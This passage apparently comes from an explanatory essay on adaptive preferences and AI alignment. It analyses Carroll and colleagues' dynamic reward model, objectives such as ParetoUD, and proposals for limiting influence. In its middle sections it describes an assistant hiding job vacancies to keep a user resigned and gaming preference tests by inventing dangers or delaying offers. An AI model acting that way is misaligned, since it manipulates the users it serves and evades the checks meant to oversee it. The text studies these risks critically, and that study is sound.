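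Terlazzo instead protects respect by applying her requirements to options. We can then say that the villager's circumstances have limited her autonomy without saying that nobody could autonomously prefer working at home. Khader counts a preference as the person's own if it survives better options or would survive them, while Terlazzo requires that the person has actually kept it, on reflection, with better options available. A forecast that the villager's preference would survive could therefore meet Khader's test but not Terlazzo's. Forecasts about new kinds of job are unreliable, which is a reason to prefer Terlazzo's stricter test. But under that test, no woman in the village can show that her preference is her own until the employer starts hiring.

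Doubts about one preference also shouldn't reduce a person's say in general. Suppose the village has to choose between a weaving shed and a better road, and the learner halves the weight of everyone whose preferences look adapted. Each of the women whom the employer excluded would then have half as much say as the employer.

*Adaptive preferences in medicine* makes a similar case for patients. It recommends examining how a patient's outlook and circumstances shaped each other long before she met a doctor, instead of judging her preferences in isolation.

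### When the learner shapes what it measures

A system that advises the villager every day can change what she wants, and its reward may give it an incentive to do so. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, models this with a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process has states of the world, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one fixed reward function. The dynamic version adds the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. This state determines how she scores each outcome, and the system's actions can change it.

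We can apply the scores from one of their examples to the villager. Each day, an assistant either shows her the vacancies in town or hides them. She is hopeful the next day if it shows them and resigned if it hides them.

| Her state | Her score if the assistant shows vacancies | Her score if it hides them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hopeful | 5 | 0 |
| Resigned | 25 | 20 |

Whether she is hopeful or resigned, she would rather see the vacancies. But she gives higher scores when she is resigned, so an assistant that maximises the total of her daily scores will hide them. If she starts out hopeful, showing them for ten days gives a total of 50, and hiding them until the last day gives 185. Adding up the scores this way counts a 20 she gives when resigned as better than a 5 she gives when hopeful, though she may only have lowered her standards.

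An assistant that looked only one day ahead would show her the vacancies, but being short-sighted doesn't make a system safe. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets readers' attention at first but later loses their trust. A recommender that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait that one planning further ahead might avoid.

Rewarding the assistant when preferences pass the tests would give it other ways to cheat. If it earns a point for every preference that survives the information test, it can tell the villager that the town is dangerous and then leave that belief uncorrected in the test. If it earns a point when she refuses a real offer, it can delay the offer until she dreads the road. Someone independent of the assistant should therefore choose the facts, the offers and the timing. Comparing its users with a randomly chosen group that it doesn't advise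 would also help show how much it has changed them.

### Whose scores should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a system whose user may change, including the initial, final and natural-shifts objectives described earlier. Two invented ten-day cases show how these objectives handle adaptation.

- *Release*: a resigned villager rates a day at home at 3.5 and a day in town at 1.5. If the system gets the job opened, she goes to town, doubtfully at first, and from the second day rates it at 5.5.
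- *Resignation*: another woman already works in town, which she rates at 5.5, and she rates home at 3.5. If the system talks her into going home, from the second day she rates home at 7.5.

| Objective | Whose wants score each day | Does it favour release? | Does it favour resignation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | Those she has that day | Yes | Yes |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Yes | Yes |
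| Initial reward | Those she starts with | No | No |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | No | No |
| Constrained real-time | Those she has that day, but the system may not change them | No | No |
| Myopic | Those she has that day, with no thought for later days | No | No |
| Privileged | Those the designer thinks are right | Depends on the designer | Depends on the designer |
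| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have, none of which may be worse served than if the system did nothing | No | No |

The objectives that would free one woman from resignation would also lead the other into it, and those that would protect the second would leave the first resigned. Only the privileged objective can treat the cases differently, because the designer has already decided which wants are right. Carroll and colleagues argue more generally that the formal model may not determine the right objective, since a different story with the same numbers can reverse our judgement.

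ParetoUD, their own proposal, picks a policy that no possible version of the person thinks is worse than inaction, and that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. It generalises the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's suggestion that a nudge is acceptable if the person agrees, both before and after, that it helps. It works well for their example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Undecided Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher all think staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career.

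But under ParetoUD, the resigned villager's current preferences can block a change that would free her. They might not block it if she also valued having the choice, for example if she would be glad to see the job open even though she didn't expect to take it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't explicitly represent preferences about how one's own preferences change.

They also match the objectives to existing methods. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time resemble the real-time objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback for chatbots resembles the final objective if each word counts as a step, and the myopic objective if each reply counts as one. They conclude that designers must either add value cautiously, at the risk of favouring inaction, or make difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable.

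### Limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, tries to state such judgements openly. In their 2026 proposal, a system tries to improve a person's estimated well-being while respecting five requirements:

- *Inner coherence*: it limits conflict between her immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
- *Reflective endorsement*: she shouldn't much regret the result when she looks back on it. (A thoroughly resigned woman would have no regrets.)
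- *Bounded influence*: it limits how far and how fast her preferences move away from a baseline path.
- *Epistemic integrity*: factual errors behind her preferences shouldn't grow, on average. This would forbid the assistant from inventing dangers in town.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should preserve or widen her options.

The third and fifth can conflict. Suppose opening the job would turn the villager's lead of 2 for home into a lead of 2 for town, a shift of 4 in one day, and the daily limit is 1. If the baseline is that nobody intervenes, bounded influence forbids the system from helping to open the job, while empowerment recommends it. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline isn't enough when existing preferences reflect structural harm, such as discrimination. If the baseline is instead that the employer hires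 fairly, the same limit would allow the system to help. The villager's case therefore depends on the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran leave open, along with the size of the limits and how to measure a shift in preferences. Their proposal is a formal sketch without experiments.

### If preferences are the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that we can solve the problem by choosing among a person's preferences. A system can aim for informed preferences when people change because they learn something. But when someone's preferences adapt to an oppressive environment, the new ones aren't better informed than the old ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an assistant with a standard of good assistance, and using preferences as data for learning that standard. People who rate chatbots already do something like this when they judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless, rather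 than saying what they want for themselves.

On their account, a good assistant stays uncertain about a person's values and avoids applying her preferences from one context to another without good reason. When options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It also lets her values change but doesn't manipulate them.

The tests would still be useful to such an assistant. If the villager's preference failed the option-set test, the assistant should not assume that what she said while the job was closed still holds once it opens. If her preference failed the information test, the assistant should mention the pay. Neither result would establish a new preference to satisfy in place of the old one, so the assistant could ask her about a trial or arrange one, but it couldn't simply move her to town.

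However, adaptation can also affect how people decide what good assistance is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people concerned to agree on the standards, and suggest that those most affected by a harm might be the ones to judge it. In the village, these are the women who may have stopped expecting anyone to tell them about jobs. They might sincerely agree that an assistant needn't mention any.

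*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) faces a similar difficulty. It proposes that AI systems approximate what the people affected would agree to, using simpler methods where resources are limited. It assumes the agreement should maximise mutual benefit, in terms of people's preferences or welfare. If the villager has come to think that 8 is good pay, a job at 8 may look like a fair bargain to everyone, including her. A learner could then apply the option-set test to the agreement itself by asking whether she would still accept 8 if a second employer were hiring.

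### Judging a claim about adaptation

Anyone who reads that a learned preference is adapted, or that it isn't, can ask:

1. Does the claim concern what the person would choose if the option opened today, if it had always been open, or after she had lived with it? Did the researchers decide this before they saw the result?
2. What shows which options she had, and which she thought she had?
3. Did anyone correct her beliefs separately from widening her options?
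4. Did she make the choice, say that she would make it, or did a model predict it? If a model did, had it seen anyone choose an option like the new one?
5. If the claim is that she adapted, what shows that she had stopped wanting the other option while it was closed?
6. If the claim is that she didn't, was the offer real and affordable, did she believe it, and did it last long enough for old habits to fade?
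7. How much does the verdict change when the researchers vary the assumptions behind it?
8. Did the system that learned the preference also control her options or information, and did it gain from the answer?
9. Has she heard the claim, and could she dispute it?
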